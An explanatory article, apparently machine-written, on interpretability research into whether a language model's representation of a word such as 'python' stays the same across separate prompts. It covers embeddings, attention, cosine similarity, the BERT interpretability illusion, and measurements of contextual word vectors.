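# Does a language model have one concept of "python"? Local and global concept representation across prompts

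## What happens inside a language model when it reads the word "python"?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models. The program turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, transforms them through many rounds of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. It computes these vectors afresh for every text, so the same word has different vectors in different conversations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this arithmetic, often talk about a model's "concept" of a thing, as if the program stored one item for snakes and another for Paris and retrieved the right one whenever the subject came up. Since the vectors change from text to text, it is not obvious that anything in the program fits that description.

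The word "python" means a snake in one prompt, "My pet python sheds its skin", and a programming language in another, "My python script crashed". A human reader tells the two meanings apart without noticing, but a language model has to do it through arithmetic that starts from the same six letters in both cases.

According to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of today's language models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of similar layers, and "decoder-only" means that it predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it.

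### From letters to a stored vector

A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can be part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cuts "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634 in its vocabulary, while " is", with the space in front, is token 318. These numbers only identify entries in the vocabulary, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20, as Svozil points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025).

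Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word gets one token in the middle of a sentence and a different one at the start of a text. Capitalization adds more forms. *The Technical User's Introduction to LLM Tokenization* (2024), a programmer's notes on a talk about tokenizers, uses "python" to show that the tokens change with a preceding space, punctuation and letter case. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count as many as six forms of a single word, which here would be "python", "Python" and "PYTHON", each with and without the space. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, GPT-4's tokenizer stores 3,784 as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each. Sometimes one form is a single token while another is split. Llama 3's tokenizer keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", according to *Attention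 is Case-Sensitive* (2026).

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, include a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each token it receives. This row is the token's static embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers that is the same in every prompt. "Python" at the start of a text and " python" in the middle of one have separate rows, and nothing in the architecture marks the two rows as belonging to the same word. The model may therefore start from different vectors for the word in two prompts about the same snake.

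Training brings such rows at least partly together. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) lists the five nearest neighbours of "football" in a small text model's embedding table, and they include "Football", "baseball" and "hockey". Land and Meister tried to measure how much the duplication hurts prediction. When they trained small English models with a tokenizer that mostly avoids it, prediction error fell by about 1 percent at most. Error also fell in Russian, but did not change significantly in Korean. So the split seems to be a modest handicap, and some models may not have it. Land and Meister based their scheme partly on attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, which seems to handle spaces and capitals with separate markers.

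In the two prompts above, as it happens, the word is in lower case and follows a space both times. Both runs look up the same row. (Some tokenizers may cut " python" into pieces, but then they cut it the same way twice. It is simpler to treat it as one token.)

The *Pre-Strings Lectures* compare that row to an entry in the Oxford English Dictionary, which lists every sense a word can have, while the sentence determines which one applies. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) shows that the rows in RoBERTa-base already carry some meaning, rather than being placeholders with all the meaning added later. RoBERTa-base is an older open model with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens and 768 numbers per row. It is not decoder-only, but it has the same kind of table. Grindrod and Grindrod used an algorithm to sort the rows into 200 clusters of near neighbours, then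 examined the clusters by hand. Many held word fragments or words with a common ending, but the paper lists 67 as clear cases of words that belong together by meaning, including clusters for animals, clothing and body parts.

A token has only one row, however, so whatever the row holds about snakes and whatever it holds about programming have to fit into the same numbers. For older word embeddings there is a neat account of how they fit, which Svozil sets out with the word "bank". Under one mathematical model of how text arises, the stored vector is roughly an average of hypothetical vectors for the separate senses, and each sense counts in proportion to its frequency. For "python" that gives

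v(python) ≈ p(snake) · v(snake) + p(language) · v(language)

where the two frequencies p add up to one. In a collection of text where most pythons are programs, the average lies closer to the programming sense. Nobody should take the formula as an exact description of the table in a modern transformer, but it makes the right point: the row summarises the word's whole career in the training text and contains no information about which python is meant this time.

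### Layer after layer

The static embedding is the first entry in a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

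after attention = before + output of the attention block

after the layer = after attention + output of the feedforward block

An activation is the vector at a token's position after a given layer, for a given text. Each layer adds to this vector rather than overwriting it, so the original embedding of " python" stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this. A large model repeats the two additions many times; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

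Feedforward blocks (also known as multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) process information within one position, and attention blocks move it between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Information about "pet" can therefore reach the vector at "python" only through attention.

Attention works through units called heads, several to a layer. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices from the weights, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the query there and compares it with the key at each position j it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product, meaning that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. After division by a constant, a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to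 one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions:

result at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · value(j)

One more matrix converts the result back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at position i.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one head's scaled scores at " python" in the snake prompt are 0 for "My", 2 for " pet" and 1 for " python" itself. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Two thirds of the mixture that this head adds to the vector at " python" then comes from " pet". The vector, which previously stood for any python, now contains information about pets that the feedforward block and every later layer can use.

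The condition j ≤ i in the formula is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the second prompt, "My python script crashed", the word that settles the sense is "script", which comes after "python". When the model computes the vectors at " python", it can use only "My" and " python", so the vectors would be identical if the sentence were "My python sheds its skin". They may well lean towards programming, but only because training on text biased the weights that way. The evidence from "script" can affect only the vectors at " script" and " crashed", which can also draw on " python".

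Comparing the activations at "python" from these two prompts therefore means comparing a vector computed with a clue to the word's sense and one computed without it. An experiment on word senses in a decoder-only model needs to put the clue before the word or read the activation from a position after the clue.

Context clearly pulls the vectors apart as they pass through the layers. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, put 15 ambiguous words into two sentences each, one per sense, and ran them through three small models, including GPT-2. The two versions separated by a factor of up to 5.6 by the final layer, while sentences with unambiguous words showed no such split. This is a crude measure of what happens to the ambiguous word itself, because Pandey and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the tokens of a sentence, and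 the other words also differed between the two sentences.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a final matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

### What lasts and what does not

The computation described so far involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights (the embedding table, the matrices in the attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the final matrix) come from training. Svozil notes that they stay fixed while the model generates ordinary replies, so they are the same in the snake conversation and the script conversation. Activations are specific to one text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, makes the same distinction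 in plainer terms, saying that what a model gets right comes either from training or from the current context.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window, which is up to a million tokens in Anthropic's flagship models. Earlier turns of a chat count towards it because the application resends them with each new message, and the model processes them like any other earlier tokens.

Within one context, software usually does keep some activations. To process each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, in every head of every layer. Because of the causal mask, these never change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The text and the weights fully determine what is in the cache, so it isn't a private memory. If it were deleted, running the text through the model again would produce the same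 numbers, apart from rounding.

When the model computes the vector at " python" in one conversation, it has no access to the activations in the other. But both vectors start from the same row of the embedding table, and the same matrices transform them. Layer 20, for example, multiplies the output of layer 19 by the same numbers in every prompt. This is a good reason to expect training to produce one pattern for "snake" that the model uses wherever snakes come up, because the later layers then need only one way to detect it. But the weights might equally produce patterns that can be interpreted only alongside the other activations in the same context. Two prompts could also "share" a concept in more than one sense.

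### Comparing two vectors

The model cannot compare the two runs, but a researcher can, by saving the activations from each and measuring how alike they are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product of the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

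In two dimensions, the dot product of u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. If v is (−4, 3) instead, the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the vectors are at a right angle. If v is (6, 8), which is u at twice the length, the cosine is 1 because cosine similarity ignores length.

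Intuition from two dimensions misleads in one respect, because random vectors typically have much smaller cosines in high dimensions. On a flat page, two arrows drawn at random often have a cosine of 0.5 or more. Svozil gives the typical size in d dimensions as about 1/√d, which is about 0.04 for the 768-number vectors of a small model. A score of 0.3 between two random vectors of that kind would be extraordinary. But activations from a trained model are not random vectors, and two unrelated ones can score far above 0.3.

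## What would it mean for two prompts to share one concept?

To say that two prompts share a concept may mean that their activations are alike, which cosine similarity measures. It may also mean one of several other things, and a model can pass a test for one of these meanings while failing a test for another. It helps to separate the concept from the word first, because the two prompts about pythons have very little in common besides the word.

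### Sharing a word, sharing a concept

The snake prompt and the script prompt share a word without sharing a concept. Other pairs share a concept but not the word for it, such as "My python script crashed" and "First run pip install numpy". Pip is the program that Python programmers use to install add-ons, so both prompts concern the language. To find out whether a model has one concept of the snake, a researcher needs two prompts that both use "python" in that sense, such as "My pet python sheds its skin" and "The zoo's python ate a rat". In both, the clue comes before "python", so the causal mask lets the model use the clue when it processes that word.

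Activity inside a model sometimes tracks a word rather than its meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron (a single unit in a feedforward block) in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts share only the name that the model is about to print, but someone who saw this neuron active in both might conclude that they share a concept.

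*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. Its example is "bank". A reader may need the rest of the sentence to tell a river bank from a financial institution, but the concept of a financial institution should then be much the same in every sentence that involves it. On this definition, a model that needs the word "pet" to settle which python the writer means can still have a global concept of the snake. The definition also excludes anything that works in only one context, so we need experiments to show whether a model has concepts in this sense.

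### Six possible links

The least that two prompts can share is a starting vector, which you can check for by running the tokenizer on both and comparing the token numbers. Two prompts that use the word "python", one for the snake and one for a script, pass this test, while "python" and "pip install" fail it. As a test for shared concepts, it gives the wrong result in both cases. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) gives an example from BERT, an early language model from Google. The single row for "rock" in BERT's embedding table covers both the stone and the music, and its nearest neighbours include "stone" (with a similarity of 0.46), "metal" (0.38), "pop" (0.37), "punk" and "boulder" (both 0.34).

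Nearby activations would be better evidence, because the vectors in later layers contain information about the context. A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between the activations for "python" in the two snake prompts and check that it is higher than the similarity between a snake prompt and the script prompt. The comparison is essential because unrelated activations can also have high cosine similarity. But cosine similarity depends on everything in the vectors, and the information about snakes may be a small part of that.

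A common direction concerns only that part. Here the claim is that some fixed vector φ exists, the same for every prompt, for which the dot product

snake score = φ · h

is high when the activation h comes from a text about snakes and low when it does not. Under what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, adding φ to an activation should also push the model's output towards snakes. The natural test is to find φ with one set of prompts and try it on prompts of a different kind.

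A made-up example shows that the nearness of two vectors can be a poor guide to whether they match along a given direction. Suppose each vector has three numbers, where the first is the snake score and the other two hold everything else about the text. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have the same snake score, but their cosine similarity is only 1/101, or about 0.01. Cosine similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98, for (1, 10, 0) and (−1, 10, 0), even though their snake scores are opposite.

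Two prompts may also share a direction without sharing a concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at different strengths, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Two prompts could therefore both have activations along this line and differ completely in what the model goes on to do. Hewitt optimised the vector to have this property, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model's ordinary computation works this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis predicts. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests may be only one part of how the model represents refusal. Similarly, two prompts could share a snake direction while the rest of what the model represents about snakes differs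 between them.

The claim that the activations are exchangeable is stronger, because it concerns how the later layers use them. Researchers can test it with activation patching, by copying the activation at "python" from the pet prompt into the same place in the zoo prompt. If the model continues as it would have done anyway, the two vectors may have the same function. But the later layers can still draw on "zoo", so the continuation might stay the same simply because the vector at "python" hardly matters. To check this, researchers can repeat the test with a "python" from a text about programming, which should disrupt the continuation if the vector matters.

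Two vectors can pass this test without being close, because they might differ greatly in ways that the later layers ignore. Vectors with a common direction can also fail the test. For example, swapping (1, 10, 0) for (1, 0, 10) keeps the snake score the same but changes the other two numbers, which the model may depend on.

Starting vector, nearness, direction and exchange are roughly ordered from the most modest claim to the most ambitious, but none guarantees the next. The other two links do not fit into this order.

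Two prompts might be said to share a concept if it has the same relations to other concepts in both. For example, the snake might be closer to "boa" than to "lizard", and closer to "lizard" than to "laptop", in each prompt. To test this, a researcher can measure the distances among many concepts in each context and compare the two tables of distances. The tables can match even when no vector resembles its counterpart. Similarly, rotating a map by ninety degrees preserves the distances between towns, but the arrow from one town to another then has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original arrow. A model whose contexts differed in this way would pass the test of relations. It would probably fail the test of exchange, in which a vector from one context replaces its counterpart in the other, because the later layers multiply the vectors they receive by the same fixed matrices in both contexts.

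There is some evidence that relations do persist. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models infer concepts from descriptions in varying contexts, and reports that the relationships among the concepts survived the changes of context. But these relationships need not stay exactly the same. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found in six model families that a context moves different concepts by different amounts or in different directions. The vector differences between concepts would all stay the same only if the context added the same vector to every concept, so some of them must change, and the distances may change too.

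The last link is consistent answers, the only one an ordinary user can check. The user can ask in both conversations whether pythons are venomous, what they eat and how long they grow, and compare the answers. This test treats the model as a black box. Matching answers are compatible with almost any internal structure, including two separate stores of facts, since two encyclopedias from different publishers will also agree that pythons are not venomous.

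Different answers to two prompts are also weak evidence that the model represents the concept differently. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the opening notes of a course on interpretability, describes research on censorship in DeepSeek's models, which refuse to discuss some sensitive topics although their activations contain the relevant information. If one prompt triggered the refusal and another did not, the answers would differ even if the model represented the topic the same way both times.

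### The interpretability illusion

A direction can also track a concept in some texts but not in others, and researchers will miss this if they look at only one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to establish what individual neurons in BERT represent. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), therefore explicitly distinguishes local concepts from global ones.

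Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the final-layer activation at a special token that starts every input and serves as a summary of the whole. A "neuron" in this paper is one of those 768 entries. For each neuron they chose, they read the ten sentences in a collection that gave it the highest values.

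The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have persuaded most readers that they knew what the neuron did.

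To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
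| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Surprisingly, people found patterns in random directions just as often as in single neurons, though these directions are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons and nobody had reason to expect them to represent anything. The patterns also changed with the collection. A neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to where the sentences lie in the space. The four collections occupy regions so different that a linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. Sentences in the same neighbourhood tend to resemble each other, so ten of them look like a theme almost whichever direction one picks. Some of the patterns may also have depended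 on the annotator, since one reported 23 patterns in 40 directions and another reported 40 patterns in 25.

To describe what a model might really have learned, the paper defines three kinds of concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, then from any starting point in the space, moving along its direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
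- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction is meaningful only in the region where sentences from one collection lie.
- A **local concept** is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie near each other, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

BERT did have some global directions. The test was to sort each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and check whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection, between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-token pairs passed, but only 1.9 percent passed in all four. Both rates are far above chance, at which 1.7 percent of pairs would pass in one collection and practically none in all four. The tokens with the most such trends were the quotation mark and common words like "can", "is" and "was". The test covered only tokens that occur at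 least 100 times in every collection, so it was poorly suited to finding something as specific as a python.

For the question of separate prompts, the result needs careful handling. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors for whole sentences, and the activation at a single word may behave differently. Their "local" also differs from "built from one context". A cluster of snake sentences could contain sentences from thousands of unrelated conversations, all close together because the model treats them alike. Such a concept would be local by their definition, and yet those conversations would share it in the sense of having nearby activations. ("Global" has a second use as well. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, apply it to a description of a network's computation that holds in every context. The weights are global in that sense,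 whatever the activations do.)

The illusion was one reason researchers gave up on individual neurons, as Shone and Dunlap recount, but opinion of individual neurons has recently improved. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts positive and negative values separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

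These results contradict the 2021 paper less than they seem to, because they concern units inside the feedforward blocks. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of those units separately, which makes individual units natural to study. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the 768 entries of the vector that passes between layers. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing in the network singles out the individual entries of that vector. This may be why random directions did just as well.

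*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) still draws practical advice from the episode, recommending that researchers choose their texts carefully or confirm an explanation on several datasets. A snake direction found in posts by pet owners represents at best a dataset-level concept until researchers show that it also works in zoology papers and adventure novels.

### Does a concept have to stay the same?

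All this assumes that a shared concept stays the same when the context changes. Bau Lab describes concepts as invariants, internal structures whose role doesn't change with the language or phrasing. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) turns this idea into a test called conceptual invariance, which a network passes if it forms the same representation of an abstract concept however the input presents it. Across 600 prompts in Llama-3.1 70B, the representations of "antonym" and "category" were stable, but those of "previous" and "next" were not. So whether prompts share a concept can depend on the concept, even within one model.

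Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that even in people the stability of concepts may be an illusion, and that people construct every concept and word meaning anew each time they use it, so that "no idea is ever the same twice". A language model also computes its activations anew for each text, but recomputing can give the same result. A calculator works out 7 × 8 from scratch every time and always gets 56. The contextualist must also claim that the results differ from one occasion to the next in ways that matter.

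Carston (2010), in *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*, takes an intermediate position, holding that words have stable meanings which listeners adjust into a concept for the occasion. Grindrod argues that transformers work in a somewhat similar way, and places them within an old dispute in the philosophy of language. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" is true for some purposes and false for others, although none of its words obviously depends on context as "I" and "here" do. Contextualists think that any word can vary with context in this way. Radical contextualists add that a word's fixed meaning is the wrong sort of thing to be part of what a speaker says on a given occasion. Semantic minimalists reply that each sentence has a literal meaning that stays the same, whatever else speakers use it to communicate.

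In Grindrod's view, transformers fit the contextualist account in one respect. Attention modifies practically every word in every context, even if nothing in the static embedding triggers the change. But the static embedding is a vector of the same length as the contextual ones, and it already carries meaning, as the neighbours of "rock" show. It can therefore serve as the standing meaning that radical contextualists consider unfit for the purpose. Grindrod assumes that assigning vectors to words amounts to interpreting them, and admits that this is controversial. For those who reject the assumption, Grindrod suggests treating the transformer as a scientific model of a system that interprets language.

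Even if Grindrod is right, this standing meaning belongs to the word. The transformer starts from one vector for "rock" and modifies it into a kind of stone or a kind of music, just as it would modify "book" into an object or a story. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive for words with unrelated meanings, and "python" is one. A static embedding also cannot connect "python" with "pip install", because they have no token in common. A global concept of the programming language would have to form in the later layers, after attention has brought in the context, and the architecture allows this but does not guarantee it.

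If the experiments found nothing stable across prompts, one could conclude either that the model has no concept of a python or that it has one that varies. Psychologists face a similar choice about people. The philosopher Edouard Machery has argued that psychology should drop the term "concept". In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr replies that this argument depends on defining concepts as stable and independent of context, and that there is good reason to reject the definition. Two researchers could likewise accept all the same measurements of a language model and disagree about whether it has a concept of a python.

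## How alike are a word's activations in separate prompts?

The first careful measurements date from 2019, soon after language models began to give a word a different vector in each sentence. Researchers did not yet know whether a model used a few fixed vectors for each word, such as one for the snake and one for the programming language, or computed a new vector for every context. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared ELMo, a two-layer recurrent network, with BERT and GPT-2, both twelve-layer transformers.

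The test sentences came from a collection in which the same words keep turning up. "Dog", for instance, occurs in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". For every word with at least five contexts, Ethayarajh computed the activation at each occurrence and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

self-similarity(w) = average of cos(h_j, h_k) over all pairs of occurrences j ≠ k

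Here h_j is the activation at occurrence j, in a given layer. The result is 1 if the word has the same vector everywhere. (Hu and colleagues describe the variation within one concept with the same kind of pairwise comparison, but keep the whole table of similarities instead of averaging it.)

A further measure concerns how well one fixed vector could stand in for all the word's activations:

maximum explainable variance(w) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

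The σ's are the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the word's vectors. The numerator, σ₁², is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their best-fitting line through the origin, and the denominator is that total. The ratio is 1 if all the vectors lie on that line.

Neither number means much alone, because activations of unrelated words are also similar. In GPT-2, two words picked at random had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This is anisotropy: the activations all lie within a narrow cone. If random words score 0.99, a score of 0.95 for "dog" means that two dogs are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore computed each measure for randomly sampled words in the same layer and subtracted it:

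corrected self-similarity(w) = self-similarity(w) − average cosine of random words

After the correction, a word's occurrences were still more alike than random words, but the margin shrank towards the upper layers in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. The corrected maximum explainable variance averaged less than 5 percent in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that these models do not simply assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors.

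In ELMo, the words whose activations varied most across contexts were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to", none of which is ambiguous in the way "python" is. Activations vary even when meaning doesn't because they also reflect the neighbouring words, the word's position and grammatical role, and, in a model like GPT-2, whatever helps to predict the next token. After "a cup of" the next word is probably a drink, and after "the president of" it is probably a country or a company. The two vectors at "of" have to differ for the model to predict well, although the meaning of "of" has hardly changed. The same is true of the vectors at "python" in "My pet python" and "The zoo's python", where the word means the snake both times. Low self-similarity therefore does not show that a word's meaning has changed, and Ethayarajh's result is compatible with the vectors sharing a stable component for the snake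 meaning while varying for other reasons.

### One pair of vectors, several verdicts

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the measure. Suppose an activation has five entries: one common to all words, one for the word "python", one for snakes, one for code and one for some other word. Take three vectors:

- "python" in a prompt about snakes: (6, 3, 2, 0, 0)
- "python" in a prompt about code: (6, 3, 0, 2, 0)
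- an unrelated word: (6, 0, 0, 0, √13)

Each vector has a squared length of 49. The dot product of the two python vectors is 36 + 9 = 45, so their cosine is 45/49. The snake python and the unrelated word share only the first entry, so their cosine is 36/49.

Ethayarajh corrects for the common entry by subtracting the cosine for random words from the cosine for the two pythons. Another way is to delete the common entry and recalculate the cosine. The pythons become (3, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 2, 0), with a dot product of 9 and a squared length of 13 each, so their cosine is 9/13, or about 0.69. One can also delete the entry for the word, since the tokenizer already guarantees that the word is the same.

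| Measure | The two pythons | Snake python and unrelated word |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 45/49 ≈ 0.92 | 36/49 ≈ 0.73 |
| Raw cosine minus the score for unrelated words | 9/49 ≈ 0.18 | 0 |
| Cosine without the common entry | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 0 |
| Cosine without the common and word entries | 0 | 0 |

The two activations of "python" are nearly identical, barely related, fairly similar or completely different, depending on the row. All the rows are correct, and the last comes closest to what we want to know about senses, but in a real model nobody has labelled the entries.

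Maximum explainable variance behaves the same way. For two vectors of squared length 49 with dot product d, it equals (49 + d)/98. This gives 0.96 for the two pythons and 0.87 for the snake python and the unrelated word, and the corrected figure is the difference, 0.09. A reader who saw only the corrected figure might think the two pythons had almost nothing in common.

The 5 percent figure also seems too low. When vectors have similar lengths, the formula above cannot give a value much below their average cosine. Random words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, yet the uncorrected explainable variance for a single word averaged only around 30 percent in layers 2 to 11, and it was below 5 percent in ELMo and BERT. Standard software for this kind of analysis first subtracts the average vector, which would explain the low values. If that happened here, the 5 percent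 excludes the average and, with it, whatever all of a word's occurrences have in common.

The part that a word's vectors share across contexts is useful. Ethayarajh took the first principal component of each word's vectors in BERT's first layer and used it as a fixed vector for the word. On SimLex999, a set of human ratings of word similarity, these vectors scored 0.315, while GloVe's static embeddings scored 0.194.

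### Where the common part comes from

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a handful of entries in the vector. Since a dot product is a sum, one can work out what each entry contributes to a cosine:

contribution of entry i = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

In the invented example, the common entry supplies 36 of the 45 parts. The imbalance is greater in GPT-2's last layer, where three of the 768 entries supplied 97 percent of the average similarity between random words. Timkey and van Schijndel call such entries rogue dimensions. Their values depend heavily on whether the token is a full stop or comes first in the text, which has little to do with what a word means.

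Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual entries to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2, the entries that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. To correct for this, they standardized the activations by subtracting each entry's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no entry counts for more just because its numbers are large. Similarities between words then agreed better with human ratings in nearly every layer, and the late layers, which had done poorly before standardization, did about as well as the middle ones. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the rogue dimensions, the results changed a great deal.

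A study from October 2026 puts all entries on the same scale before it measures anything. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined six decoder-only models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They chose 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They split the average vector for each word in each role into four parts:

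average vector = overall mean + word + role + what is specific to this word in this role

The word accounted for 19 to 38 percent of the variation in activations between tokens, the role for 1 to 3 percent, and the combination of word and role for 2 to 8 percent. The remaining 56 to 72 percent was due to the particular context.

Houghton and colleagues compared occurrences of many different words, so their word share measures how much knowing the word helps to locate a token. Ethayarajh reported a different quantity, but the word share gives a better idea of the proportions than "under 5 percent" does. More than half of the variation is specific to one context, and a substantial part recurs wherever the word appears.

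The small part for word and role is also relevant to words with two uses. Houghton and colleagues removed the difference between nouns and verbs that is shared across words, then trained a classifier on some occurrences of a word and tested it on others. In the largest model of each family, the classifier distinguished the word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90 and 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The activations for "walk" as a verb must therefore share something across sentences beyond what they share with "walk" as a noun and with other verbs. A model could keep a word's senses apart in the same way, although noun and verb are grammatical roles, not senses.

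### The same noun in thousands of contexts

In most layers, a word's occurrences are not scattered among those of other words, despite the large share for context. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) uses four-sentence passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at a noun in the fourth sentence. The model, Qwen3-8B, therefore has three full sentences of context before it reaches the noun. This avoids the problem of clues that come after the noun, which the causal mask prevents from affecting the noun's activation.

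They built sets of 10,000 passages, ranging from 25 nouns with 400 passages each to 5,000 nouns with two passages each. For each occurrence of a noun, they took as many nearest neighbours as there were other passages with that noun, and counted how many of those neighbours were the same noun. With 5,000 nouns, the test is whether the nearest of the 9,999 other vectors is the only other occurrence of the same noun.

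In the early and middle layers, the answer was almost always yes. In the last layers, the share of yes answers fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still about a thousand times the rate expected by chance. Osman and colleagues do not fully explain the drop. One plausible reason is that the vector at the end of a passage has to become a prediction of the next token, and two passages that end in the same noun often continue differently.

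This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring one word across very many separate prompts in a recent model. The result shows that the nearest neighbour of one "python" activation is likely to be another "python" activation. Because the passages have no sense labels, it does not show whether the nearest neighbour of a "python" that means the snake also means the snake.

### Do the occurrences group by sense?

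Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) examined word senses in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, ran each through BERT and plotted the word's vectors in two dimensions. For "die", the vectors formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the vectors were roughly ordered by how many people died.

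Coenen and colleagues also ran a numerical test, because a flat map of 768-number vectors can be misleading. They used texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. For each sense, they averaged BERT's vectors over the training texts to get a centroid. They then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest centroid. This method scored 71.1 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. Always guessing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8.

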